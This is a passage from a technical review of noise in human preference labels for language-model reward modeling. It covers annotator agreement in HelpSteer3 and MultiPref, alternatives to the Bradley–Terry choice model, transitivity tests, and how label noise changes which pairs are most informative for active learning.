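HelpSteer3 appears far more consistent than MultiPref. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected judgements on more than 40,000 pairs from over 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Agreement in the released data, measured by weighted kappa, is 0.89, compared with 0.27 for MultiPref. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large differences more than small ones.

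Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, used HelpSteer3's individual votes to test whether strong preferences predict agreement. They held out one vote at a time, kept the case only if the remaining annotators all favoured the same response, and checked whether the held-out annotator favoured it too. They measured closeness by the average strength of the remaining votes, which they called evidence. The test used 7,165 held-out votes from 2,467 pairs.

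| Evidence from the other votes | Held-out votes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1 to 1.5) | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Middle (between 1.5 and 2.5) | 1,864 | 100% |
| High (2.5 to 3) | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement is 3.65 percentage points higher in the high bin than in the low bin, with a 95% interval from 2.98 to 4.32. The difference is small because agreement is already high in the low bin. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two independent answers would agree that often only at a score gap of about 4, but most votes in the low bin are "slightly better".

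This results from how Wang and colleagues prepared the data. For each pair, they kept the three votes closest to each other and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points. Opposite votes can therefore remain only if they are 1 and −1, since even 2 and −1 are three points apart. The third vote must then also be 1 or −1, so every remaining disagreement about which response is better is a two-to-one split among "slightly better" votes.

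In such a split, the audit can hold out only the dissenting vote, because holding out either of the others leaves two annotators who disagree. The remaining two votes both have a strength of 1, so the case falls in the low bin. The middle and high bins show 100% agreement because the way the data was prepared keeps any disagreement out of them.

The counts fit this explanation exactly. Each unanimous pair supplies three held-out votes and each split pair one, so 2,467 pairs with 7,165 votes must include 118 split pairs. The low bin has 3.65% disagreement among 3,236 votes, which is also 118 votes.

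The same preparation hides disagreement within the low bin. If five annotators judge an exact tie and each answers 1 or −1 by tossing a coin, at least three answers must match, so the three retained votes are always unanimous. They are unanimous 62.5% of the time with four annotators and 25% of the time with three. A pair can therefore show full agreement simply because more people judged it.

Holding out a vote normally prevents a circular result, but here the filter had already compared all the votes, including the held-out one. Khorasani and colleagues caution that their rates apply only where the remaining annotators agree, and that the audit cannot distinguish a larger reward gap from less noise. Filtering raised measured agreement in an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024). Weighted kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the researchers kept the three closest ratings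 out of up to five and removed annotators who often disagreed with others.

### Agreement with a reference label

Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, labelled the same pairs again using several methods and compared the results with a set of "gold" labels. Fewer than 20 trained annotators had produced the gold labels under a strict protocol, using search engines and language models to help check facts and code.

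| New annotation | Matches gold label, objective pairs | Matches gold label, subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

People working without language models matched the gold label five points less often on subjective pairs. But subjectivity isn't a measure of closeness. Two wrong answers to a mathematics question can be almost equally bad, and choosing between a dull story and a lively one can be easy.

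The gold set probably contains few near-ties, because the team prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded any pair the annotator could not decide on. Liu and colleagues describe some of the ambiguous pairs as two requests for clarification that differ only in phrasing. Agreement on a random sample of pairs would probably be lower than 81% and 76%.

Another check by Liu and colleagues shows that bad labels also occur on clear pairs. They used reward models to screen the labels in public datasets, keeping some and reversing others. People who judged samples of the results agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversals. Most of the reversed labels must have been plain errors on pairs with a visible difference, because people would have agreed with reversals on near-ties only slightly more than half the time. Removing only near-ties would have left those errors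 in the data.

### Stand-ins for the reward gap

All these studies lack the true reward gap, so any claim about close pairs depends on what the researchers used in its place.

Stated strength is the most common choice, but annotators use the same scale differently. In HelpSteer3, one company managed the annotators for general, science and coding prompts, and their combined preferences cluster near −2 and 2. Another company managed the annotators for multilingual prompts, and theirs cluster near 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar responses. If the first explanation is right, "slightly better" means different things in different parts of the dataset.

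Strong preferences can also occur on pairs that are near-ties on average. Zhang and colleagues found that on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. A reward model that gives each response a single reward for all annotators can represent such a pair only with a gap near zero, even though these annotators see a large difference. Errors that affect an annotator's choice also affect how strong they say their preference is. For example, an annotator who overlooks a serious mistake may call the worse response much better.

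A reward model can predict the gap between two responses' scores before anyone labels the pair. Zhang and colleagues tested how well this predicted gap tracks disagreement by training a model on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings. On held-out pairs, the gap averaged 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 where they disagreed, and 0.86 where most saw a tie. Where they disagreed strongly in both directions, it averaged 1.34, closer to the value for agreement than for ties. A rule that selects the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps would therefore miss many pairs on which annotators split.

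In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants' choices matched a model's predictions much less often when the model predicted a small gap. The paper fitted a logistic model to 291 "much better" choices, after dropping the slight preferences because of their low consistency. It then ranked the predictions for participants outside the training data by how far the predicted probability was from one half. The model predicted the participant's choice correctly on 88.8% of the most confident quarter of pairs, 83.7% of the most confident half, 76.2% of the most confident three quarters and 72.8% of all pairs. From most to least confident, the four quarters therefore had accuracies of about 89%, 79%, 61% and 63%. The comparison cannot show whether a mismatch comes from an unreliable label or a wrong prediction.

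The researchers note that 72.8% approaches the 73.9% repeat rate for strong preferences. A model could exceed 73.9%, because the repeat rate measures agreement between two noisy answers, whereas a model's prediction need not contain that noise. If the more likely answer has the same probability on every pair, a repeat rate of 73.9% means that a perfect model could predict 84.6% of labels. The maximum falls to 73.9% only if the answers to some pairs are 50/50 and the answers to the rest are certain.

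Jha estimated closeness from the difference in overall quality between the two language models that wrote the responses, a measure that depends little on the votes on any one pair. Jha divided MultiPref into thirds by this difference and found that the expert and crowd labels differed on 48.1% of pairs from the most closely matched models, 50.3% in the middle third and 51.4% from the most unequal models. This is weak evidence against a link between closeness and disagreement. A better model often gives the worse answer to a particular prompt, so pairs from unequal models can still be near-ties. The three rates also average 49.9%, more than twice the 23.6% on pairs where each group was unanimous, so they must include pairs whose group label depended on a tie-breaking rule, and those pairs could hide a trend.

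The vote split is the riskiest stand-in for closeness when researchers use the same votes to measure agreement. If three annotators judge every pair and every pair has a gap of exactly 1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 41% of pairs will get a unanimous vote and 59% will split two to one. Sorting by the split then produces a "clear" group in which any two annotators always agree and a "close" group in which they agree a third of the time, even though all the gaps are identical.

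As a secondary comparison in their HelpSteer3 audit, Khorasani and colleagues checked individual votes against the overall label calculated from them, and found 100% agreement at every strength other than a tie. The calculation guarantees this result, because votes of 1, 1 and −1 average one third, which rounds to zero, so every split pair becomes a tie and only unanimous pairs keep a winner. The researchers disregarded the comparison for that reason. A sounder test would sort pairs by the unfiltered votes of some annotators and measure agreement among other annotators.

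Annotators' behaviour can be used to measure difficulty without relying on their votes. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read the two responses before choosing. Moving back and forth between them at least twice was significantly more common among annotators who disagreed (p = 0.002), while re-reading was more common among those who agreed. The researchers interpret the back-and-forth as indecision. It could also reflect responses that are long or hard to compare, so the measure would need to be checked against pairs whose reward gaps are known by design.

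## Whether one noise level fits all pairs

People may answer inconsistently on close pairs for several reasons, and each reason leads to a different formula for how often they choose the better response. Some formulas put excess noise on near-ties, some put it on clear pairs, and others make it depend on the prompt or on how different the two responses are. Most of the evidence comes from research on how people choose between snacks, lotteries and shapes, because preference datasets for language models rarely contain the comparisons needed to test these formulas.

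### Seven accounts of a noisy label

In this table, Δ is the reward gap between the better and worse responses. The last three columns give the chance that an annotator chooses the better response.

| Account | Formula | Example | Δ = 0.2 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant scale | σ(Δ) | – | 55.0% | 73.1% | 98.2% |
| Scale set by the prompt | σ(Δ/q) | q = 2 | 52.5% | 62.2% | 88.1% |
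| Scale set by the distance between responses | σ(Δ/d) | d = 2 | 52.5% | 62.2% | 88.1% |
| Constant flip rate | (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) | ε = 0.1 | 54.0% | 68.5% | 88.6% |
| Flip rate that rises as Δ shrinks | the same, with ε depending on Δ | ε = 0.3e^(−Δ) | 52.5% | 68.0% | 97.7% |
| Threshold for noticing a difference | ½σ(Δ − τ) + ½σ(Δ + τ) | τ = 1 | 53.9% | 69.0% | 97.3% |
| People with different rewards | average of σ(Δₖ) over people k | half Δ + 1, half Δ − 1 | 53.9% | 69.0% | 97.3% |

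The prompt-dependent scale comes from Khorasani and colleagues, who call their formula the heteroskedastic Bradley–Terry model ("heteroskedastic" means that the amount of noise varies). An annotator perceives each response's reward plus a random error multiplied by q, which has the same value for all responses to a prompt. A vague request might have a large q because annotators must guess what the user wanted.

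A flip rate describes annotators who form a preference as the Bradley–Terry model predicts but sometimes record the opposite, for example by misclicking. With a constant flip rate of 10%, the better response never wins more than 90% of the time, however clear the pair. Flips lower its win rate by 9.6 percentage points at a gap of 4 but by only one point at a gap of 0.2, so a constant flip rate adds very little noise to near-ties.

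Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, assume only that an annotator's accuracy rises from 50% towards 100% as the gap Δ grows. They take this assumption from psychology and do not measure it. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies it, because σ(Δ) rises in this way. Labels on near-ties are noisier than Bradley–Terry predicts only if accuracy rises more slowly than σ(Δ) near zero. This would happen if, for example, 30% of labels flipped on exact ties and almost none on clear pairs.

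The threshold account builds on a 1967 model by Rao and Kupper, in which annotators report a tie unless the difference they perceive exceeds τ. If the interface doesn't allow ties and annotators toss a coin instead, the model gives the formula in the table. The same formula describes a population in which half the people see a gap of Δ + τ and half see Δ − τ, so no number of votes on one pair can distinguish the two explanations. A constant scale of 1.25 also gives similar results, with 54.0%, 69.0% and 96.1% at the three gaps.

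### Near-duplicates and trade-offs

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a near-duplicate pair and a trade-off pair with the same reward gap are equally noisy, but research on choice gives a reason to doubt this. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a 1969 experiment in which Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. People picked it 85% of the time against a rectangle of similar shape but only 67% of the time against one of a different shape, even though the difference in area was the same. In log-odds, the rates are 1.73 and 0.71, so the noise scale was about 2.4 times as large for the dissimilar shapes.

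Choices between lotteries follow the same pattern. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012), whose data He and Natenzon also discuss, adjusted a risky and a safe lottery until each student chose between them about equally often. Students chose a third lottery, better than the safe one in every respect, over the safe lottery 95% of the time but over the risky one only 78% of the time. If the risky and safe lotteries are equally attractive, a single noise level for all pairs would make these two rates equal.

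The statistician L. J. Savage gave an informal version of the argument. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. If a bell is added to the bicycle, the child still can't decide, but would immediately choose the bicycle with the bell over the one without. The two bicycles are like a near-duplicate pair, and the bicycle and pony are like a trade-off pair.

He and Natenzon study a formula that fits these cases, the moderate utility model:

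p = F((u(i) − u(j)) / d(i, j)).

Here u is the value of an option, F is an increasing function such as σ, and d measures how different the two options are. d must behave like a distance, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be very far from C. They prove that choices fit this formula exactly when they satisfy moderate transitivity. For example, if people choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, they must choose A over C more than 60% of the time. If all pairs shared a single noise scale, they would have to choose A over C more than 80% of the time.

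Suppose F is σ and d is the length of the feature difference z. The near-duplicate pair from the running example has a reward gap of 0.2 and a length of 0.2, so 73.1% of annotators choose the better response. The trade-off pair has the same gap but a length of 1, so only 55.0% do, which makes its label much less reliable.

It is unclear whether this applies to written responses. People can see the shape of a rectangle or a bell on a bicycle at a glance, but two long answers may differ in only one sentence, which the annotator may overlook. If so, the threshold account would apply, and near-duplicates would be the noisier pairs.

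Differences in taste can also make noise grow with distance. If annotators weigh accuracy and clarity differently, their reward gaps vary more on pairs with a longer z. He and Natenzon include a model of this kind, Thurstone's covariance probit, in which d is the standard deviation of the perceived difference between two options. Taste is a less plausible explanation for the rectangle results, because the question about area has a correct answer.

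### A test that needs no true rewards

Comparing responses A, B and C in all three pairs, as annotators did in the earlier example, tests whether the noise scale is constant. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a preference, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal the reward gap divided by the noise scale. The reward gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so if the scale is constant, the log-odds of preferring A to C equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C.

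If annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, each preference has odds of 1.5 to 1. In a model that adds log-odds, these odds multiply, so annotators should prefer A to C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69.2% of the time. Other models predict different rates.

| Account, with A over B and B over C both at 60% | A preferred to C |
|---|---|
| Scale grows with distance, and A is twice as far from C as from B | 60.0% |
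| Constant flip rate of 10% | 68.8% |
| Constant scale | 69.2% |
| Threshold of 1 | 69.5% |
| Flip rate of 0.3e^(−Δ) | 72.4% |
| Scale of 2 on the two close pairs and 1 on A and C | 83.5% |
| Constant scale, but half of annotators rate B higher by 2 and half lower by 2 | 86.1% |

A rate well above 69.2% for A over C suggests excess noise on the close pairs, which makes their rates understate the reward gaps. The theory of comparability predicts a rate below 69.2% if A and C differ more from each other than either does from B, because that makes them harder to compare. The two effects could also cancel out.

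The last row shows the most serious alternative explanation for a high rate. Suppose B is written in a style that some people love and others dislike. Every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale of 1, but their disagreement about B moves the votes on both close pairs, A–B and B–C, towards an even split. They agree about A and C, so the votes on that pair are much more one-sided.

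Selection can also produce a high rate. If a researcher picks A–B and B–C because their first few votes were nearly even, some of those pairs will have larger gaps than the votes suggest. Collecting new votes after choosing the triple avoids this problem.

The exact shape of the curve matters little. Sun and colleagues consider a version in which annotators' errors follow a normal distribution instead of a logistic one, and the predicted rate is then 69.4%.

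A conventional significance test with 80% power needs about 190 independent answers on each of the three pairs to distinguish 83.5% from 69.2%, and about 4,300 on each to distinguish 72.4% from 69.2%. A researcher could therefore detect a doubling of the noise scale from a single triple, but would have to combine many triples to detect the milder excess noise that a rising flip rate would cause.

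The test also can't detect a noise scale that depends only on the prompt, because all three log-odds are then divided by the same q and still add up.

### Tests on human choices

The public preference datasets contain almost no triples to test. Khorasani and colleagues counted the comparisons in their HelpSteer training data after removing ties. None of the 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 has responses compared in a loop. Of the 22,756 prompts in HelpSteer3, 22,112 have a single distinct pair and only one has a loop.

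If the comparisons contain no loops, a Bradley–Terry model with a separate reward for each response fits any set of preference rates perfectly. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, describe Bradley–Terry scores as a projection, meaning the set of scores whose differences come closest to the observed log-odds. For rates of 60%, 60% and 83.5% on a triple, the projection gives 66.3%, 66.3% and 79.4%, so it gets all three wrong. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, base their tests on such discrepancies. They prove that if the comparisons form a tree, which has no loops, the discrepancies are always zero and the tests can't detect any lack of fit. Their data example is professional basketball.

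A reward model with shared features connects different prompts because it applies the same weights θ to all of them, so it could fit badly even without loops. But inadequate features might also cause a bad fit, so the fit wouldn't isolate the noise.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) tested single-scale models on two sets of human choices. In one experiment, 31 people chose between every pair of 17 snacks. In the other, people judged which of two distorted images looked more like an original, with 40 answers for each of 4,800 comparisons. Si checked whether each triple satisfied strong transitivity: if people choose A over B and B over C at least half the time, they must choose A over C at least as often as they make either of those choices. Every single-scale model has this property, whatever the shape of its curve.

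| | Snacks | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Triples | 680 | 22,400 |
| Violate strong transitivity | 41.8% | 29.8% |
| Violate moderate transitivity | 10.7% | 3.4% |
| Violate weak transitivity | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| A mixture of people can't explain the rates | 0% | 0.1% |

In one snack triple, 84% of people chose KitKat over M&M's and 58% chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, but only 61% chose KitKat over Fruit Snacks. One explanation is that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. Si shows that a mixture of people with fixed preferences produces the same rates without anyone answering at random. In this mixture, 58% of people rank the snacks, from best to worst, as KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks; 23% as Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's; 16% as Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat; and 3% as KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's.

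A separate task in the snack experiment supports this explanation. People compared each snack with a reference chocolate bar ten times. Of the 31 people, 26 were consistent across all ten comparisons for both Fruit Snacks and M&M's. Nine of those 26 preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, and six had the reverse order.

The violation rates overstate the evidence against a single scale because they come from observed rates with no allowance for sampling error. If everyone tossed a coin on all three pairs, about three quarters of triples would violate strong transitivity. With 31 answers per pair, much of the 41.8% could be due to sampling error.

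The mixture explanation's good fit shows that differences between people are enough to explain the choice rates, but it doesn't rule out that some comparisons are also harder than others. With only three options, a good fit is also weak evidence. A mixture of people can produce any rates for which the rate of choosing A over B, plus the rate for B over C, minus the rate for A over C, lies between 0 and 1. If the rates for A over B and B over C are both 60%, the rate for A over C can be anything from 20% to 100%. Larger sets are a stricter test, and the mixture explanation still fitted all 6,188 sets of five snacks.

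Tests of strong transitivity are poor at detecting excess noise on near-ties. Extra noise on the two close pairs, A over B and B over C, lowers their rates and makes the rate for A over C relatively high. Strong transitivity allows this, so rates of 60%, 60% and 83.5% pass the test. Si's violations occur when the rate for A over C is too low, so they relate to comparability and differences in taste.

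*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds violations of strong transitivity in language models' preferences, including choices in moral dilemmas. The violations were statistically significant for every model and dataset tested, and no single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise could explain them. Each test concerned one model, so differences between judges can't be the cause. The result provides little evidence about human annotators, but a single noise scale may also be wrong for labels from an AI judge.

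A test that finds no violation doesn't prove that preferences are transitive. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, therefore starts by assuming that transitivity fails and tests whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. Weak transitivity, the weakest kind, requires only that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most prefer A to C. This is hard to confirm on near-ties. If exactly 55% of answers favour the better response on each of three pairs, Toyoda's test needs more than 420 answers per pair to confirm transitivity at the 5% level. Even then, the result would not support a constant noise scale, because every row in the table of chain predictions is consistent with weak transitivity.

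### What binary votes cannot reveal

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove how little a split vote reveals about its cause. They score a choice of the first response as +1 and a choice of the second as −1, and describe each pair with three numbers:

- μ is the average score over all annotators, so the first response wins with probability (1 + μ)/2.
- τ is the persistent component, the variance between annotators in their own average scores. (It is unrelated to the threshold τ above.)
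- α is the share of answers that would be a tie, a refusal or "can't compare" if the interface allowed it. When it doesn't, the model assumes that annotators toss a fair coin.

Anonymous votes determine only μ. They are compatible with any τ and α that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². For a 50/50 split, μ is zero and the conditions reduce to τ + α ≤ 1. The possible combinations then form a triangle whose corners correspond to very different situations.

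| Cause of a 50/50 split | τ | α | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers at random | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Two equal groups have firm, opposite preferences | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Everyone sees a tie but has to choose | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

More votes from new annotators don't help distinguish the three situations, because all three produce the same data. Asking the same annotators again identifies the two groups. Allowing ties distinguishes forced choices from random answers. A team that wants to know both τ and α needs both repeated answers and data collected with a tie option.

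The value of repeated questions follows from a short calculation. Two answers scored +1 or −1 have a product of 1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree, so the probability of disagreement is half of one minus the average product. For two different annotators the answers are independent, and the average product is μ². For one annotator asked twice, it is the average of that person's squared mean score, which equals μ² + τ over the population. Therefore

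disagreement between people = (1 − μ²)/2,

disagreement within a person = (1 − μ² − τ)/2,

and the difference is τ/2.

Suppose two people disagree 40% of the time, and one person changes their answer 25% of the time when asked again. The difference is 15 percentage points, so τ is 0.30. These rates could come from two equal groups, one that prefers the first response 99.7% of the time and another that prefers it 45% of the time. The same identity holds for averages over many pairs, so a team can estimate the average persistent component by repeating each question once.

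The identity also distinguishes the two explanations of Bradley–Terry noise, which single labels cannot do. At a gap of 0.2, two annotators disagree 49.5% of the time under either explanation. If the noise comes from fixed personal biases, each annotator gives the same answer when asked again, and τ is 0.99. If it comes from randomness within each person, annotators also contradict their own earlier answers 49.5% of the time, and τ is zero.

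The specialists in the Chinese painting study provide a rough example with real data. Their agreement rates imply that two specialists gave different answers at least 30% of the time, while individual specialists changed their own answers 7% to 22% of the time. Because the study allowed ties, the difference between these rates isn't exactly τ/2, but a positive difference still indicates persistent disagreement. The calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent apart from their stable preferences. Some specialists may have remembered their first answers, which would violate this assumption and make the difference look larger.

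Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on simulated answers. They also caution that persistent disagreement need not reflect legitimate differences in values, since an annotator who misreads code the same way every time also contributes to τ.

Knowing τ for a pair still doesn't reveal everyone's preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying the different types of annotator in a mixed population requires rankings of at least three responses, rather than pairwise choices alone.

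Binary votes also leave the prompt's noise scale, q, undetermined, because they fix only the ratio of the reward gap to q. Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response can help if the question refers to a known amount of reward. Suppose 62.2% of annotators prefer the first response, which fits both a gap of 1 with q = 2 and a gap of 0.5 with q = 1. In the first case, 50% will perceive that response as better by at least one unit of reward. In the second, only 37.8% will. Asking whether the response is better by at least one unit therefore separates the two cases, but only if annotators judge "one unit" in terms of reward. If they take it to mean "one unit relative to my uncertainty", both cases give 37.8%.

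Khorasani and colleagues nevertheless fitted a scale for each prompt, using the prompt's features and the strength labels. They then used the fitted scale to train a language model directly on preferences. With a reward model as judge, its responses on 800 prompts beat those of a model trained with a constant scale 57.7% of the time, counting ties as half. The fitted scale may be useful even if it doesn't measure annotators' noise. Khorasani and colleagues note that it can also absorb errors in the auxiliary models used to fit it, and they prove that variation in response length can create differences in scale unless the method corrects for length.

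### Which departures have evidence

Differences between people are the best-supported departure from a single reward with constant noise. The repeated snack choices show stable, opposite preferences directly. For language model responses, the strongest evidence is the share of MultiPref pairs on which annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. Misreading could also produce such votes, so repeated answers on these pairs would strengthen the evidence.

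There is good evidence that noise grows with the difference between options when people compare rectangles or lotteries. Extending this to pairs of written responses is only an analogy, although a plausible one for trade-off pairs.

Liu and colleagues' check of reversed labels also provides some evidence of label errors on clear pairs. It shows that flips occur, but not that they occur at the same rate on every pair.

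When people compare language model responses, the noise scale may depend on the prompt, annotators may not notice differences below some threshold, and labels may flip more often near ties. All three are plausible but unconfirmed, and the last two would add noise on close pairs, where it matters most for active selection. No published study appears to have used the chain of log-odds to test for this extra noise. For a single prompt with three responses, detecting a doubled noise scale on the close pairs would take about 570 answers, or $740 at $1.30 each. Asking the same annotators some questions again and allowing ties would help show whether a high rate of choosing A over C came from noise or from a response that divides opinion.

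## How the form of the noise changes the most informative gap

The weight p(1 − p), which leads selection rules to pick near-ties, is correct only under the Bradley–Terry model. If annotators' choices follow a different curve, each pair needs a different weight, and the most informative pair may have a gap well above zero. Depending on its form, excess noise can either strengthen or remove the reason for labelling near-ties.

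### Information from any choice curve

Let p(Δ) be the probability that an annotator prefers the first response at a reward gap of Δ. The curve can have any smooth shape, and p′(Δ) is its slope. As before, y is 1 if the annotator picks the first response and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the answer's log-likelihood with respect to Δ is (y − p)p′ / [p(1 − p)], and Fisher information is the average square of that derivative. Since (y − p)² averages p(1 − p), one factor of p(1 − p) cancels, leaving

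I(Δ) = p′(Δ)² / [p(1 − p)].

A simpler argument gives the same result. If n people judge a pair, the share who prefer the first response has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by the slope p′ converts an error in the share into an error in the gap, so the estimated gap has a variance of 1/(n × I(Δ)).

In a linear model, each label adds I(Δ)zzᵀ to the information matrix H, so the D-optimal gain is log(1 + I(Δ)zᵀH⁻¹z). *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (Atkinson and Woods, 2015) gives the weight I(Δ) for a broad family of regression models.

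Under Bradley–Terry, near-ties are informative because the logistic curve is steepest at a gap of zero. The formula divides the squared slope by the variance of the answer, so unpredictable answers lower a pair's information, but the steep slope at near-ties more than makes up for this. These opposing effects are hard to see in the simplified formula because the slope and the variance both equal p(1 − p), which reduces the whole expression to p(1 − p).

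### Four kinds of noise

The table shows the information in one label at four gaps. Percentages compare each figure with the Bradley–Terry value at the same gap. The figures apply when the fit uses the correct curve.

| Noise | Δ = 0 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry only | 0.250 | 0.197 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
| Constant 10% flip rate | 0.160 (64%) | 0.115 (58%) | 0.045 (43%) | 0.002 (11%) |
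| Scale doubled on every pair | 0.063 (25%) | 0.059 (30%) | 0.049 (47%) | 0.026 (149%) |
| Scale doubled on trade-offs only (trade-off / other pair) | 0.063 / 0.250 | 0.059 / 0.197 | 0.049 / 0.105 | 0.026 / 0.018 |
| Curve flat at zero | 0 (0%) | 0.192 (97%) | 0.143 (136%) | 0.026 (149%) |

The next table applies these weights to the three example pairs, again with H equal to the identity matrix. The near-duplicate and the trade-off each have a gap of 0.2, and the clear pair has a gap of 2.

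| D-optimal gain | Near-duplicate | Trade-off | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry only | 0.010 | 0.221 | 0.100 |
| Constant 10% flip rate | 0.006 | 0.147 | 0.044 |
| Scale doubled on every pair | 0.002 | 0.060 | 0.048 |
| Scale doubled on trade-offs only | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.100 |
| Curve flat at zero | 0.001 | 0.029 | 0.134 |

If every label has the same probability ε of being flipped, the slope of the choice probability is multiplied by 1 − 2ε at every gap. At a tie the variance stays at 0.25, so the information is multiplied by (1 − 2ε)², which leaves 64% of it when ε is 10%. On a clear pair the variance also rises, so the information falls further. At a gap of 4, only 1.8% of annotators would choose the worse response without flips, so such a vote is strong evidence that the gap is smaller than it seemed. With 10% flips, 11.4% of recorded votes favour the worse response, and 86%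 of those are flips. Constant flips therefore increase the advantage of near-ties. A label at a tie carries as much information as 2.4 labels at a gap of 2 without flips, and as much as 3.6 with 10% flips.

Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) prove in *CoAct* that symmetric flips with probability ε leave at most (1 − 2ε)² of the information in a clean label. Their method sends some pairs to human annotators and lets a language model label the rest, and their main theorem counts each of the model's labels at this maximum. With 10% flips the maximum is 0.64, but only exact ties reach it. At a gap of 4, a label carries 0.11 of the clean information. The model labels the pairs on which its own answers are most consistent, which probably include many with large gaps, so 0.64 may be much too high.

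Doubling the noise scale on every pair halves the slope of the preference curve at a tie, which cuts the information there to a quarter. At a gap of 4, the information increases by half, because the preference rate drops from 98.2% to 88.1%, where the curve is still rising. At a gap of about 3.3, doubling the scale leaves the information unchanged. A team doesn't need to know a scale that is the same on every pair, because it is only a choice of units. The trade-off also remains more informative than the clear pair, although by less.

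**A larger scale on trade-offs.** Doubling the noise scale only for trade-offs reverses the ranking. The share of annotators who choose the better response in the trade-off pair falls only from 55.0% to 52.5%, but the D-optimal gain falls from 0.221 to 0.060, below the clear pair's 0.100. The ranking reverses once the trade-off's noise scale exceeds 1.54 times the clear pair's. The rectangle experiment implied a ratio of 2.4 between dissimilar and similar shapes, which would be more than enough to reverse the ranking if it carried over to written responses. If a pair is noisy enough, the D-optimal design leaves it out. *Optimal Designs for Two-Level Factorial Experiments with Binary Response* (2010) shows that in experiments with four possible settings, the D-optimal design uses only three of them if the variance at the fourth is much larger.

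Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, derives the same weight from a model of limited attention. A label's information about the reward is β²p(1 − p), where β measures how closely the annotator attends to the relevant difference and corresponds to 1/s. Xing separates pairs that are "hard because close" from pairs that are "hard because hidden", such as a correct answer paired with a fluent one that contains a subtle falsehood. Annotators can split evenly on a hidden difference even when it is large. As β approaches zero, the label's entropy approaches its maximum of one bit while its information about the reward falls to zero, so entropy sampling would choose the pairs that annotators can't judge.

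If the scale s grows with the distance between responses so that it equals the length of z, the length cancels and the gain becomes log(1 + p(1 − p)), with p = σ(Δ/‖z‖). The near-duplicate's gain then rises from 0.010 to 0.179, well above the clear pair's 0.100 and close to the trade-off's 0.221. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model in which answers are unreliable both for nearly identical items and for very different ones. The best pair under this model is a predicted tie between items a moderate distance apart.

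**A curve that is flat at zero.** Suppose that

p = ½ + (σ(Δ) − ½)(1 − e^(−|Δ|)).

When the flip rate is 50% at a tie and falls towards zero as the gap grows, the probability of choosing the better response has zero slope at a tie, so a label there carries no information. The most informative gap is about 1.2, where 69% of annotators choose the better response and a label has a Fisher information of 0.196. At a gap of 0.2, only 50.9% choose the better response, and a label carries 12% of the information it would carry under the Bradley–Terry model without flips.

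This kind of noise is especially harmful to Zhao and Jun's aim of ordering every pair correctly. When the gap Δ is near zero, the chance that a labeler picks the better response exceeds 50% by an amount that shrinks with Δ², so the number of labels needed grows as 1/Δ⁴ instead of 1/Δ². At a gap of 0.2, a majority vote needs about 8,300 labels instead of 270 to be right 95% of the time.

### Steepness and error rates

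On an exact tie, annotators choose each response half the time under every curve in the table, yet the information in one label ranges from 0.25 to zero. That information depends on how fast the preference rate changes with the gap, relative to the standard deviation of an answer, so how often labels are wrong doesn't determine it.

A simulation in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) partly supports the distinction between uniform flips and flips concentrated on hard cases. Uy trained logistic regression on three ordinary classification datasets, including one of tumour measurements labelled benign or malignant, and compared uncertainty sampling with random selection. Both kinds of flips had the same average rate across the pool. On the tumour data, flips concentrated on hard cases reduced the advantage of uncertainty sampling by about one percentage point more than uniform flips did at six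 of the eight rates tested. The other two datasets showed no reliable difference, and uncertainty sampling never did worse than random selection on average, even with 30% flips.

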